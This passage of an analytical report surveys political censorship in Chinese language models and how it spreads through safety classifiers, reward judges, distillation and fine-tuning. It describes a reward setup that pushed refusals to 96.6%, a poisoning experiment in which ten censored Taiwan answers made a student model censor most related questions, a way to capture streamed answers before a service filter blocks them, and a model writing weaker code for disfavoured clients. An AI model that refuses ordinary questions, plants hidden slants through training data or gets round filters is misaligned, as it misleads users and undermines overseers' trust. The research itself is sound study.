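| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.8 | 28.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 17.8 | 17.7 |

The test labels 862 of the prompts as harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would score 76. WildGuard's 17.8 means it let nearly all of the harmful prompts through. It scored 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own general safety test, so poor Chinese is not the main reason. Its developers may not regard this material as harmful. They may also not have built it to check facts, in which case it would also miss real political disinformation. Without the test questions, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from disinformation and how much from ordinary criticism.

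A small outside test favours the second reading. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Taiwan, examined 21 prompts that Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged but Taiwanese annotators considered safe. Eighteen involved politics. In one, a user asked a model to play the president of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and what it means for relations with China. A request for neutral analysis does not easily fit a definition based on deliberate falsehood. But the impersonation may have triggered the label, and 21 errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

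The Qwen Team also used Qwen3Guard as a reward to train Qwen3-4B. This is the clearest published example of a Chinese safety classifier being used to train another model. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into answering them. In one version, an answer received a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both it and the reasoning behind it safe, and 0 otherwise. With reasoning mode off, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was the easiest way to be labelled safe.

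A second version added a helpfulness score from another model. Unsafe answers scored at most −10, refusals scored at most −5, and all other answers kept their helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard classified 98.1% of answers as safe, up from 64.7% before training.

For harmful requests this is a sensible design, because a model that explains why it won't help with a bomb is more useful than one that gives no explanation. On political questions, the same reward would favour evasion. If Qwen3Guard marks a candid answer about Xinjiang as unsafe, that answer gets −10 and a refusal gets −5, while a pleasant paragraph about economic growth keeps its full helpfulness score. The refusal limits in GB/T 45654 create the same incentive, but a computer can apply this reward thousands of times an hour. Whether the reward had this effect on Qwen3-4B is unknown, because the published results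 cover safety, refusals, general chat, mathematics, code and science, but include no political measure.

### Judges across borders

Anyone can download Qwen3Guard and use it commercially, so a developer in Berlin could add it to a training run as a safety reward. The reward would include Qwen3Guard's political category unless the developer switched that category off or ignored its labels.

A general-purpose judge can pass on censorship even if its instructions have no political category. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, includes the instructions for a judge that scores answers to tasks with no single checkable solution. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer and considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. Under instructions like these, what counts as accurate in an answer about Taiwan depends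 on what the judge model has learned and on who wrote the reference. A frank reference answer would give some protection against a censored judge, but one from a censored model would lead even an impartial judge to mark down candid answers for not matching it.

The same report describes a filter meant to keep the model writing in English. It removes any training response in which at least 5% of the characters are Chinese, so it would delete the Chinese version of the official statement on Taiwan but keep an English translation.

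American models also judge Chinese ones. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade R1's answers in its in-house safety test, and reported that a sample of the grades agreed with human assessments more than 95% of the time. This grading was only for evaluation and did not affect R1's weights. The American company Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used an American model in training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, and says account data led to specific researchers there. Some of the exchanges were grading tasks based on rubrics (lists of scoring criteria), which Anthropic says made Claude work as a reward model. In others, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to sensitive queries about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic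 thinks this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The statement presents these as separate tasks and does not allege that Claude graded political answers. It also does not date DeepSeek's activity, name the model DeepSeek was training, or reproduce any of the political prompts. If the account is right, it shows that an uncensored judge or teacher can spread censorship. Any model that applied a rubric deducting points for criticising party leaders would produce scores that favour compliant answers. The alternatives Claude wrote could also serve as the chosen answers in preference pairs, with frank answers as the rejected ones.

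Outside evidence supports the broader accusation better than it supports this part. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on the same practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It lists legal skills, writing and question answering among the things DeepSeek extracted, but not grading or censorship.

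*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the commentary site Interconnects, describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as quite small. That is fair for reasoning or coding ability, but political training needs much less data. The Chinese annotation standard recommends at least 1,600 items in total for the eight core-values risks, which is about 1% of the number of exchanges.

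DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Babu, Reuters, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). China's Ministry of Commerce has since rejected American accusations of distillation in general. After the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). It repeated its objections on 9 September and called distillation a common and neutral technique (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the United States of double standards. None of these replies addresses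 the claim about censorship-safe answers.

### Testing a judge alone

The Qwen3Guard experiment shows that a judge can drastically change a model's refusals within one training run. No published experiment appears to show a political position passing from one model to another through a judge's scores alone. DeepSeek trained R1 with both example answers and rewards, and either could carry the same censorship, so R1 doesn't show whether scores alone are enough.

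A proper test would start with a model from outside China that had not been trained on any Chinese model's answers. Researchers would write questions about Chinese politics and matching questions about other countries, and set some aside for the final test. The model would write all the candidate answers itself, so that it could not be trained on any text from the judge.

The researchers would then train identical copies with different judges. The most informative comparison is between a censored judge and a decensored version of the same model, such as R1 and R1-1776, because two unrelated judges would differ in many ways besides politics. Both judges would get the same neutral instruction to reward accurate and helpful answers, and training would use the same β and number of steps. Several runs with each judge would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

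Finally, people who do not know which judge trained which copy would check the answers for refusals, template answers and missing facts. If the copy trained by the censored judge leaves out more about Tiananmen than the other copy, but not more about comparable events elsewhere, the judge has passed its censorship on to the copy. The questions set aside would show how far the effect spreads beyond the prompts the judge graded. Another pair of copies, trained only on the judges' scores for cooking and mathematics, would show whether any censorship passes without political prompts.

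Researchers could first run a much smaller test that needs no training. They would give both judges the same pairs of candid and compliant answers and count how often each judge picks the compliant one. Entering that rate, such as 60% or 73%, into the formula would give a rough forecast of how far training could move a model. The full experiment could then check the forecast.

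## How censored the Chinese source models are

How much censorship a student or derived model could inherit depends on how censored its source is. Published censorship rates for DeepSeek's models alone range from about 2% to nearly 100%. The studies differ in the questions they used, the services through which they accessed the models and the behaviour they counted as censorship, so most of these rates can be right at the same time.

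### R1 on sensitive subjects

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censors and other models answer. They began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but remained in the archive of China Digital Times, a bilingual site that tracks Chinese censorship. They drew up 96 topics from the site's material, covering people, historical events and broader subjects. They took most of their questions from Reddit and Twitter posts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the rest. They then removed unsafe prompts, tested the others on R1 and kept only those it censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

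R1's replies to this set were 97.3% template answers and 2.7% refusals. A developer who used R1 as a teacher on these prompts and deleted every refusal would remove about 270 answers and leave about 9,760 template answers for the student to copy.

The set leaves out prompts that R1 answered properly, so it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors sensitive questions. To measure that, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and kept all of them, regardless of how R1 responded. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90% on another 20. One of the least censored topics was the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign that ended in famine, where R1 censored 20 of the 30 questions. If no topic had a lower rate, R1 censored at least 95% of the 2,880 questions. The topics came from material deleted in China, so this figure is weak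 evidence of how R1 handles ordinary questions about Chinese cooking or train travel.

### V3 on the same prompts

Naseh and colleagues also gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek's V3 model, through Microsoft's Azure service instead of DeepSeek's own. V3 returned 1,296 template answers and 48 refusals, so it censored its answers to 13.4% of the prompts. Most of the refusals were about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

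The comparison with R1's 100% is unfair to R1 because the set was built from questions R1 censored. Suppose two equally strict models each censor a random half of a set of questions. Keeping only the questions the first model censored raises its rate to 100%, while the second model's rate stays at 50%. A set built from questions V3 censored would have favoured R1 in the same way.

This selection effect cannot explain the whole gap. R1 also censored at least 95% of the unfiltered questions on the same topics, and a model that strict would have censored far more than 13% of the larger set. R1 is clearly more censored than V3, and V3's political answers would include far fewer template answers for a student model to learn from.

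### Languages

GPT-4o translated the 10,030 prompts into three other languages. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because the set includes only prompts that R1 censored in English, so these figures don't show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese. The drop in Korean and Farsi is more informative, because large chance variation between attempts would have lowered the Chinese rate too. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect how much attention each language got in alignment and censorship training, although poor translations could also have weakened some prompts.

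*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports almost no propaganda or anti-American bias in R1's English answers to a different set of questions. GPT-4o and human annotators scored 7,200 answers from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. R1's rates were highest in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and lower in Traditional Chinese. The two studies are compatible, because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored in English. But a developer who tests R1 in English on a broad mix of questions could easily conclude that it has no political problem.

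### Refusals in Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

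BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average.

DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the work on R1, which found that the model almost never refused outright in Chinese. Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, so a filter on DeepSeek's side may have produced some of the refusals. Their keyword search, however, would understate censorship, because it would count R1's statement on Taiwan as an answer.

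A separate accuracy check finds some of what the search misses. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key elements of a correct answer. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, then added a reminder to obey the law.

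Chinese models might do worse on these questions because they are weaker or because their makers have different customers. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the set of 145, on topics that Baidu's censored search engine also covers. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on those 30, which a general lack of ability would not explain.

The timing is also consistent with the rules having caused the censorship. The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that they compared existing models and did not show that the rules caused the censorship. The refusals closely match the rules, but the evidence for a causal link comes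 mostly from what is known about the testing and filing system.

### What R1 leaves out

Counting refusals doesn't catch answers that drift away from their subject. R1 writes out its reasoning, so researchers can check whether its answer omits something that appeared in the reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara ran this check in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), using 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's official interface, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics from outside China, including the storming of the US Capitol and internet censorship in Iran.

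Hard censorship was rare, affecting 12 prompts (1.9%). Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. For the remaining topics, the researchers counted how many words from the topic's name appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer. If the reasoning used four of these words and the answer used one, the answer scored 25. On 72 topics (about 11%), the answer scored zero because R1 used at least one of the words in its reasoning but none in its answer. No comparison topic scored zero. Zeros were most common for legal institutions, politics and ideology, and history, and none occurred for technology or the environment.

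A zero is only a rough sign of soft censorship, because an answer can discuss a topic in different words, or repeat the topic's name while giving only the official line. But R1 had no zeros on the Capitol riot or the other foreign topics, so paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the zeros it did get.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to identify the missing material. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written, and compared the wording. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, such as "transparency" and "fact", and contained more words such as "innovation", which is common in the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. This part of the study is much weaker. V3 received the reasoning as a bare prompt and may have reviewed it like a draft, which would explain why "evaluation", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the missing words. V3 is also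 censored, so its replies are a poor standard for what an uncensored answer would contain.

In this study, R1 reasoned about the topic in most of its replies, but it left its reasoning blank for the prompts it censored in Naseh and colleagues' study. The difference may be partly due to the milder request to comment on an issue and the much broader range of topics, which included 103 on the pandemic and public health. The higher censorship rates came from R1 itself, not, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, from distilled versions with stricter moderation. The distilled versions censored less than 1% of the same prompts.

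### Filters that stay with the service

Chinese chat apps apply some of their censorship through filters outside the model, so people who download the model don't get those filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues distinguished this filtering from the model's own censorship by recording the traffic between the browser and the server. In March 2025 they put 80 queries to five services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. When they asked Qwen's service who leads China, the server sent the model's complete answer, which named Xi Jinping, but a filter then replaced it on the web page with a content warning.

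Of the 240 query versions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by the service, so a query counted as unblocked if the model wrote a template answer and the filter let it through. Doubao's low figure therefore does not show that it is the least censored.

The filters work at several points. Four of the services (all but Baidu's) blocked certain questions on every attempt before the model wrote anything, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The services were much less consistent in blocking answers that the model had started to write. This happened at least once in 349 cases, but on all five attempts in only 29 of them, probably because the wording of the answers varied. Some services also stopped after a web search had returned results.

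A developer can collect more from a service than the filter's warnings. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the browser before a block was on average nearly as long as a normal answer. A program that saves the text as it arrives could therefore collect candid answers that a user sees only for a moment.

The main results for DeepSeek show how much depends on the method:

| Model and access | Questions | What counted | Rate |
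|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2,880 in English on 96 sensitive topics | Template answers and refusals | At least 95% |
| V3 on Azure | 10,030 in English that R1 censors | Template answers and refusals | 13% |
| DeepSeek through an interface | 145 in Chinese | Short refusals | About 36% |
| R1 through DeepSeek's interface | 646 topics in Chinese | Errors and blank replies | 2% |
| R1 through DeepSeek's interface | The same 646 topics | Answers with none of the topic's words | 11% |
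| V3 in DeepSeek's chat app | 240 in English and Chinese | Blocked by the service at least once | 37% |

The rows for R1 on sensitive topics and V3 on Azure are the most relevant to a student or derived model, because they mainly reflect the weights and include template answers in their counts.

### Newer models

All of these tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. In October 2026, Ozerov published a much more recent comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, for the evaluation company Vals AI. It put hundreds of political questions in five languages to Chinese, American and other models. Each answer gets a score between −1 and +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would find positive, or sides with state authority.

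That measure is broader than censorship, since a model can defend a policy without hiding anything. The scores also depend on whether a refusal counts as 0, as +1 or not at all. If a refusal counts as 0, a model that refuses everything looks perfectly neutral.

Recent Chinese models now rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position instead. DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash, is an exception, with Ozerov finding a high refusal rate on political topics. The cap on wrongful refusals in GB/T 45654 encourages this shift away from refusal, but the comparison does not show that the cap caused it.

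Some Chinese models criticise the government openly. GLM-5.3 Flash's answer to whether China violates human rights began with "Yes" and described violations as extensively documented by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. GLM comes from the same family as ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test. But the larger GLM-5.3 appears to be the sixth most pro-China model in Vals AI's chart, behind R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro appears less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A teacher model's country of origin is therefore only a rough guide to what it will pass on.

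Qwen deserves the closest look because so many developers build on it. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen's answers do not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests.

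The company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that another language model judged 98 of 113 answers to the sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. Interpretic has an interest in a high figure because it publishes a decensored version of the model. It did not name the judge or say whether people had checked a sample. The rate cannot be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because the judge could also count soft censorship.

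A larger benchmark by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, covering 967 sensitive topics, had similar results. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, but because they used different sets of questions, Qwen's slant is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

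Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe how it answers questions about China's reputation. The model replied that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep the answer positive. This is weak evidence that such guidelines exist in that form, because models often invent explanations of their own behaviour, but it fits the rule that annotators should write "positively guiding" answers.

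### Travel advice and computer code

Censorship can also affect requests that have nothing to do with politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They think this may be because rock inscriptions near the site praise Mao. The comparison of R1 with o3-mini-high also found bias outside overtly political topics, and Ozerov found that some models, while helping with routine tasks, insert official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A student model trained on a Chinese model's travel guides or translations could pick up such terms even if its training data included no political questions.

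*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) makes a stronger claim, about software. It describes an experiment in which Hirundo, a company that sells fixes for AI models, had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks worked on 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

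The gaps are too large to ignore, but they come from a single model and one programming task, which Hirundo chose because it had the clearest gap among 11. Even if the client made no difference, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 tasks would pass the usual 5% significance test. The company's statistics are therefore fully reliable only if it collected new samples after choosing the task. Hirundo also accepts that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Poorer code for certain clients could be a side effect of political training, or the model may associate those clients with a different kind of software.

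Agent tools may reduce Chinese models' political slant. When Ozerov ran the models inside two coding-agent programs, they typically refused less and endorsed fewer official positions. A chatbot test could therefore overstate the slant in the text that Chinese coding agents produce, and other developers increasingly train on that text.

### Refusals outside China

American models can refuse political prompts about as often as Chinese ones. *Model Audit*, a test of how models write about political leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. The models often justified these refusals by a policy of not interfering, and the leaders in question were not Chinese. A raw refusal rate can make an American and a Chinese model look equally censored even though they may be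 protecting different people for different reasons.

American models may also apply foreign governments' restrictions. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. Its researchers, working from Australia, sent identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and five with more permissive laws, including Japan, Taiwan and Chile. Fortune (2026) reports that the American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictive countries' laws applied to users elsewhere, which the board calls "censorship-by-proxy".

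Both results make inherited censorship harder to identify. A student model that refuses to criticise Xi Jinping could have learned this from a Chinese teacher, but an American model might also refuse without any Chinese training data.

### State media in the training text

Chinese models might also repeat official positions because their pretraining text contains so many of them. Pan and Xu cite earlier research that found that widely used training data contains Chinese government positions and that these affect what models write. They add that decades of censorship have removed most accounts of protests from the Chinese web. If this explanation is right, models can pick up the slant without anyone training them to comply, and foreign models trained on the same web pages should share some of it.

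Waight and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when asked in that country's language. Ozerov found that most of the models tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. American developers have no legal duty to please Beijing, so the text in their training data is a natural explanation.

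But it doesn't explain everything, because the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Pan and Xu found that all the models they tested refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much wider than the gap between languages. This evidence isn't decisive, because a slant picked up from Chinese text could carry over into a model's English answers.

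DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come from the same base model, so they share the same pretraining text, including any state media in it. But R1 is much more censored than V3, even after allowing for the selection effect, so the difference must come from post-training. State media could have supplied the wording of the statement about Taiwan's "sacred territory", and post-training then made R1 give that statement instead of an answer.

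A model's answers may also depend on cues about who will read them. Ozerov added an instruction saying that the model was running inside a company in a particular country. Some models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A question in Chinese could be a similar cue. If so, that cue explains part of the language effect, and the amount of state media in each language matters less than it seems.

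A Llama model can have a slant from pretraining, especially in Chinese, before it is trained on any of R1's answers. A censored answer from the finished student therefore doesn't prove that the student inherited anything from R1. The starting model has to be given the same test in the same language, and only the difference between the two results can count as inheritance.

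## Models distilled from or built on Chinese models

The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show very little inherited censorship. Naseh and colleagues gave each model the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, and each refused or gave a template answer to between 15 and 30 of them (0.15% to 0.30%).

### DeepSeek's six students

R1 leaves its reasoning blank when it censors an answer. The models distilled from it rarely left theirs blank, so the researchers separately counted the cases in which a distilled model wrote some reasoning and then censored its answer.

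| Student's starting model | Censored, reasoning blank | Censored after some reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The Qwen students followed R1's pattern about a dozen times in some 40,000 answers, and the Llama students never did. Most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen massacre. In one case, a user asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits". Instead of reasoning, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, then refused in R1's exact words. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that DeepSeek's training data included some censored answers, and the matching wording supports this.

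Probably few of the 800,000 samples were political. About three quarters were reasoning problems, so most must have dealt with subjects such as mathematics and code. Because DeepSeek has not released the dataset, nobody outside the company can count the political samples in the remaining quarter.

The low rates are also a clue to where R1's own censorship came from. R1 trained on the same 800,000 samples as the students, but it then went through a final round of reinforcement learning that they never had. If the samples taught the students almost no censorship, R1 probably learned most of its own in that round, which included the safety reward model. R1-Zero fits this explanation. DeepSeek trained it from the same base model with rewards for reasoning alone, and the China Media Project's report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found almost no official guidance in its answers. The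 comparison with the students is imperfect because R1 is nearly ten times the size of the largest one, and a larger model may learn more from a few examples.

The test counts only refusals and template answers, so a student that described the 1989 protests at length but left out the deaths would pass as uncensored. It also used only English prompts. The China Media Project found softer slant in other students. It tested models that Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up, built from both Qwen and DeepSeek, and most of them stayed close to official Chinese positions. That test produced no rates, and the slant could have come from either Qwen or DeepSeek.

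Qiu and colleagues attribute a "much higher censorship rate" to the Qwen-based students, but they did not measure it themselves. They cite Naseh and colleagues, who found the high rate in R1 itself.

### The Taiwan experiment

Naseh and colleagues also tested what happens when the training data does contain political answers. They added 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to copies of a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. Each added answer had blank reasoning followed by a template reply. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that had already been post-trained.

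The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the student on each version of the data, going through it five times. They asked each copy 200 other questions about Taiwan that R1 censors, and used GPT-4.1 to classify which answers were censored. With 30 added samples, about 3% of the data, the student censored 191 of the 200 answers, and with ten it still censored 164.

They also tried different ways of choosing the ten samples:

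| Samples added to the 1,000 | Censored answers out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 template answers, chosen at random | 164 | 82% |
| 10 template answers, one from each of ten subtopics | 169 | 84.5% |
| 10 copies of one refusal, on different questions | 197 | 98.5% |
| 30 template answers, chosen at random | 191 | 95.5% |

Covering more subtopics made a difference of five questions, which could easily be chance. Using a single refusal made a much bigger difference, and ten copies of it had more effect than 30 template answers. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier for a model to memorise. It is also the easiest for a developer to find, since one search would bring up all ten copies. The template answers vary in wording and contain no apology to search for.

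Ten samples can outweigh 1,000 because training changes the student most on text that it would have been unlikely to produce. A model that is already good at mathematics can predict most of a worked solution fairly well, so the solution changes it only a little. A blank space followed by a political statement is much less predictable. The ten samples also all shift the model in the same direction, and a set of reasoning problems is unlikely to contain frank answers about Taiwan that would counteract them.

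Including the 30 Taiwan samples barely changed the student's other abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the student scored 33.8% before this training, 41.9% after training on the reasoning examples alone, and 43.4% after training with the Taiwan samples included. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the three scores were 77.0%, 84.6% and 81.2%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it solved five, five and six.

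All six copies trained on Taiwan samples scored about two to five percentage points lower on MATH-500 than the copy trained without them. Naseh and colleagues report only one score for each copy, and gaps of this size can be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, a developer would be more likely to blame the learning rate than ten answers about Taiwan. A company that checks its new model only on standard benchmarks would see a clear improvement over the original and release it.

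The censorship also spread beyond Taiwan. When the researchers asked 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, copies trained on more Taiwan samples censored more of them, although the effect was weaker than on Taiwan itself. The student had apparently learned a broader rule than to recite a set answer when someone mentions Taiwan. A developer who removes template answers on one subject can't assume that the remaining ones affect only their own subjects.

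The more Taiwan samples the training data contained, the more often the student also answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing any reasoning. The answers weren't necessarily wrong. Every Taiwan sample had blank reasoning, and the student seems to have copied this along with the political content. Developers can use this as an easy warning sign, because a program can count blank reasoning without any knowledge of China.

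The experiment tested one subject on one student model, which came from a Chinese company. The student's pretraining text probably already contained the official statements about Taiwan, so a Llama model might need more samples to learn them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of Taiwan samples or on their share of the data. If the share matters, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would have needed about 8,000 answers on Taiwan to have the effect that ten had here. If the number matters, a few dozen might have been enough. In both cases, the low rates in DeepSeek's students suggest that the data contained very little political material.

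An ordinary chat dataset could easily contain more. If a company had R1 answer 50,000 questions from its customers, and 1% of them were on subjects R1 censors, the same share as in the ten-sample version, the student would train on about 500 censored answers. If the company wanted only R1's skill at mathematics, it could avoid the problem by asking only about mathematics. In one such case, Semafor reports, the San Francisco company CTGT trained a student on finance answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that the student had not picked up the teacher's political censorship.

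### Japanese models built on Qwen

For a company that starts from Chinese weights, the question is how much of their censorship survives further training.

Japanese companies often choose Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) had found 19 open models from six Japanese companies that were based on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. Some of these appear as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and its technology development agency.

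Ito and Takaguchi tested four of the Japanese models, all built on Qwen, alongside 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. The 300 questions came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to accompany the 2024 safety requirements. Each of the three plainly political risks had 100 questions: overthrowing the state, harming national security or the country's image, and separatism. They asked everything in Simplified Chinese and cut each answer off at 100 tokens. They then searched the answers for refusals such as "sorry" or "cannot answer", and for reservations such as "as an AI language model".

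| Models | Number tested | Average rate of refusals or reservations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9 | 54% | 30% and 67% |
| Other Chinese models | 8 | 26% | 0% and 66% |
| Japanese models built on Qwen | 4 | 12% | 0% and 36% |
| Llama | 4 | 6% | 0% and 21% |

Ito and Takaguchi compare the Japanese average with 40.7% for all the Chinese models, but the Qwen average is the fairer comparison because the Japanese models all started from Qwen. The four Japanese models also varied widely. Two had no refusals or reservations, one had a rate of 11% and one had a rate of 35.7%, which is within the range of the original Qwen models. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models or the Qwen version behind each, so the developer of the model with the 35.7% rate may have removed almost half of the refusals or none of them.

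All four models had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so this step alone can't explain why only two of them stopped refusing. Ito and Takaguchi don't settle on a cause. One possible explanation is the type of model each developer started from. Their list of Japanese models includes some built on Qwen base models, which had not yet been through Alibaba's assistant training, and others built on versions that had. If refusals come mostly from post-training, a company that starts from a base model doesn't inherit most of them and has little to remove.

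A refusal rate of 0% also doesn't prove that a model is free of censorship, because the keyword search can't detect template answers. When asked about promoting division through Taiwan's democratic movement, the model with an 11% refusal rate answered that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese government opposes separatism. The model with a 35.7% refusal rate called the Uyghur independence movement illegal, violent and destructive. The evidence is somewhat better for the two models with no refusals, because Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers and confirmed that the political slant had decreased.

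The third Japanese model's refusal rate of 11% could be ordinary caution. Many of the questions ask for help with something dubious, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the time, almost twice as often. The official wording of the Japanese model's answers is better evidence that it inherited something from Qwen.

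The study also contains no questions in Japanese, although these models are for Japanese customers, who will mostly write in Japanese. The China Media Project's report for the Psychological Defence Agency partly fills this gap with a test of a model from the Japanese company Abeja. When asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. One answer was in Chinese, and another described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

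Adding a single name also changed what Abeja's model said about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. The model acknowledged Japan's control when the testers used only the Japanese name, but when they added the Chinese name, it replied that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times. Abeja built the model on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so the result fits the idea that the starting point matters.

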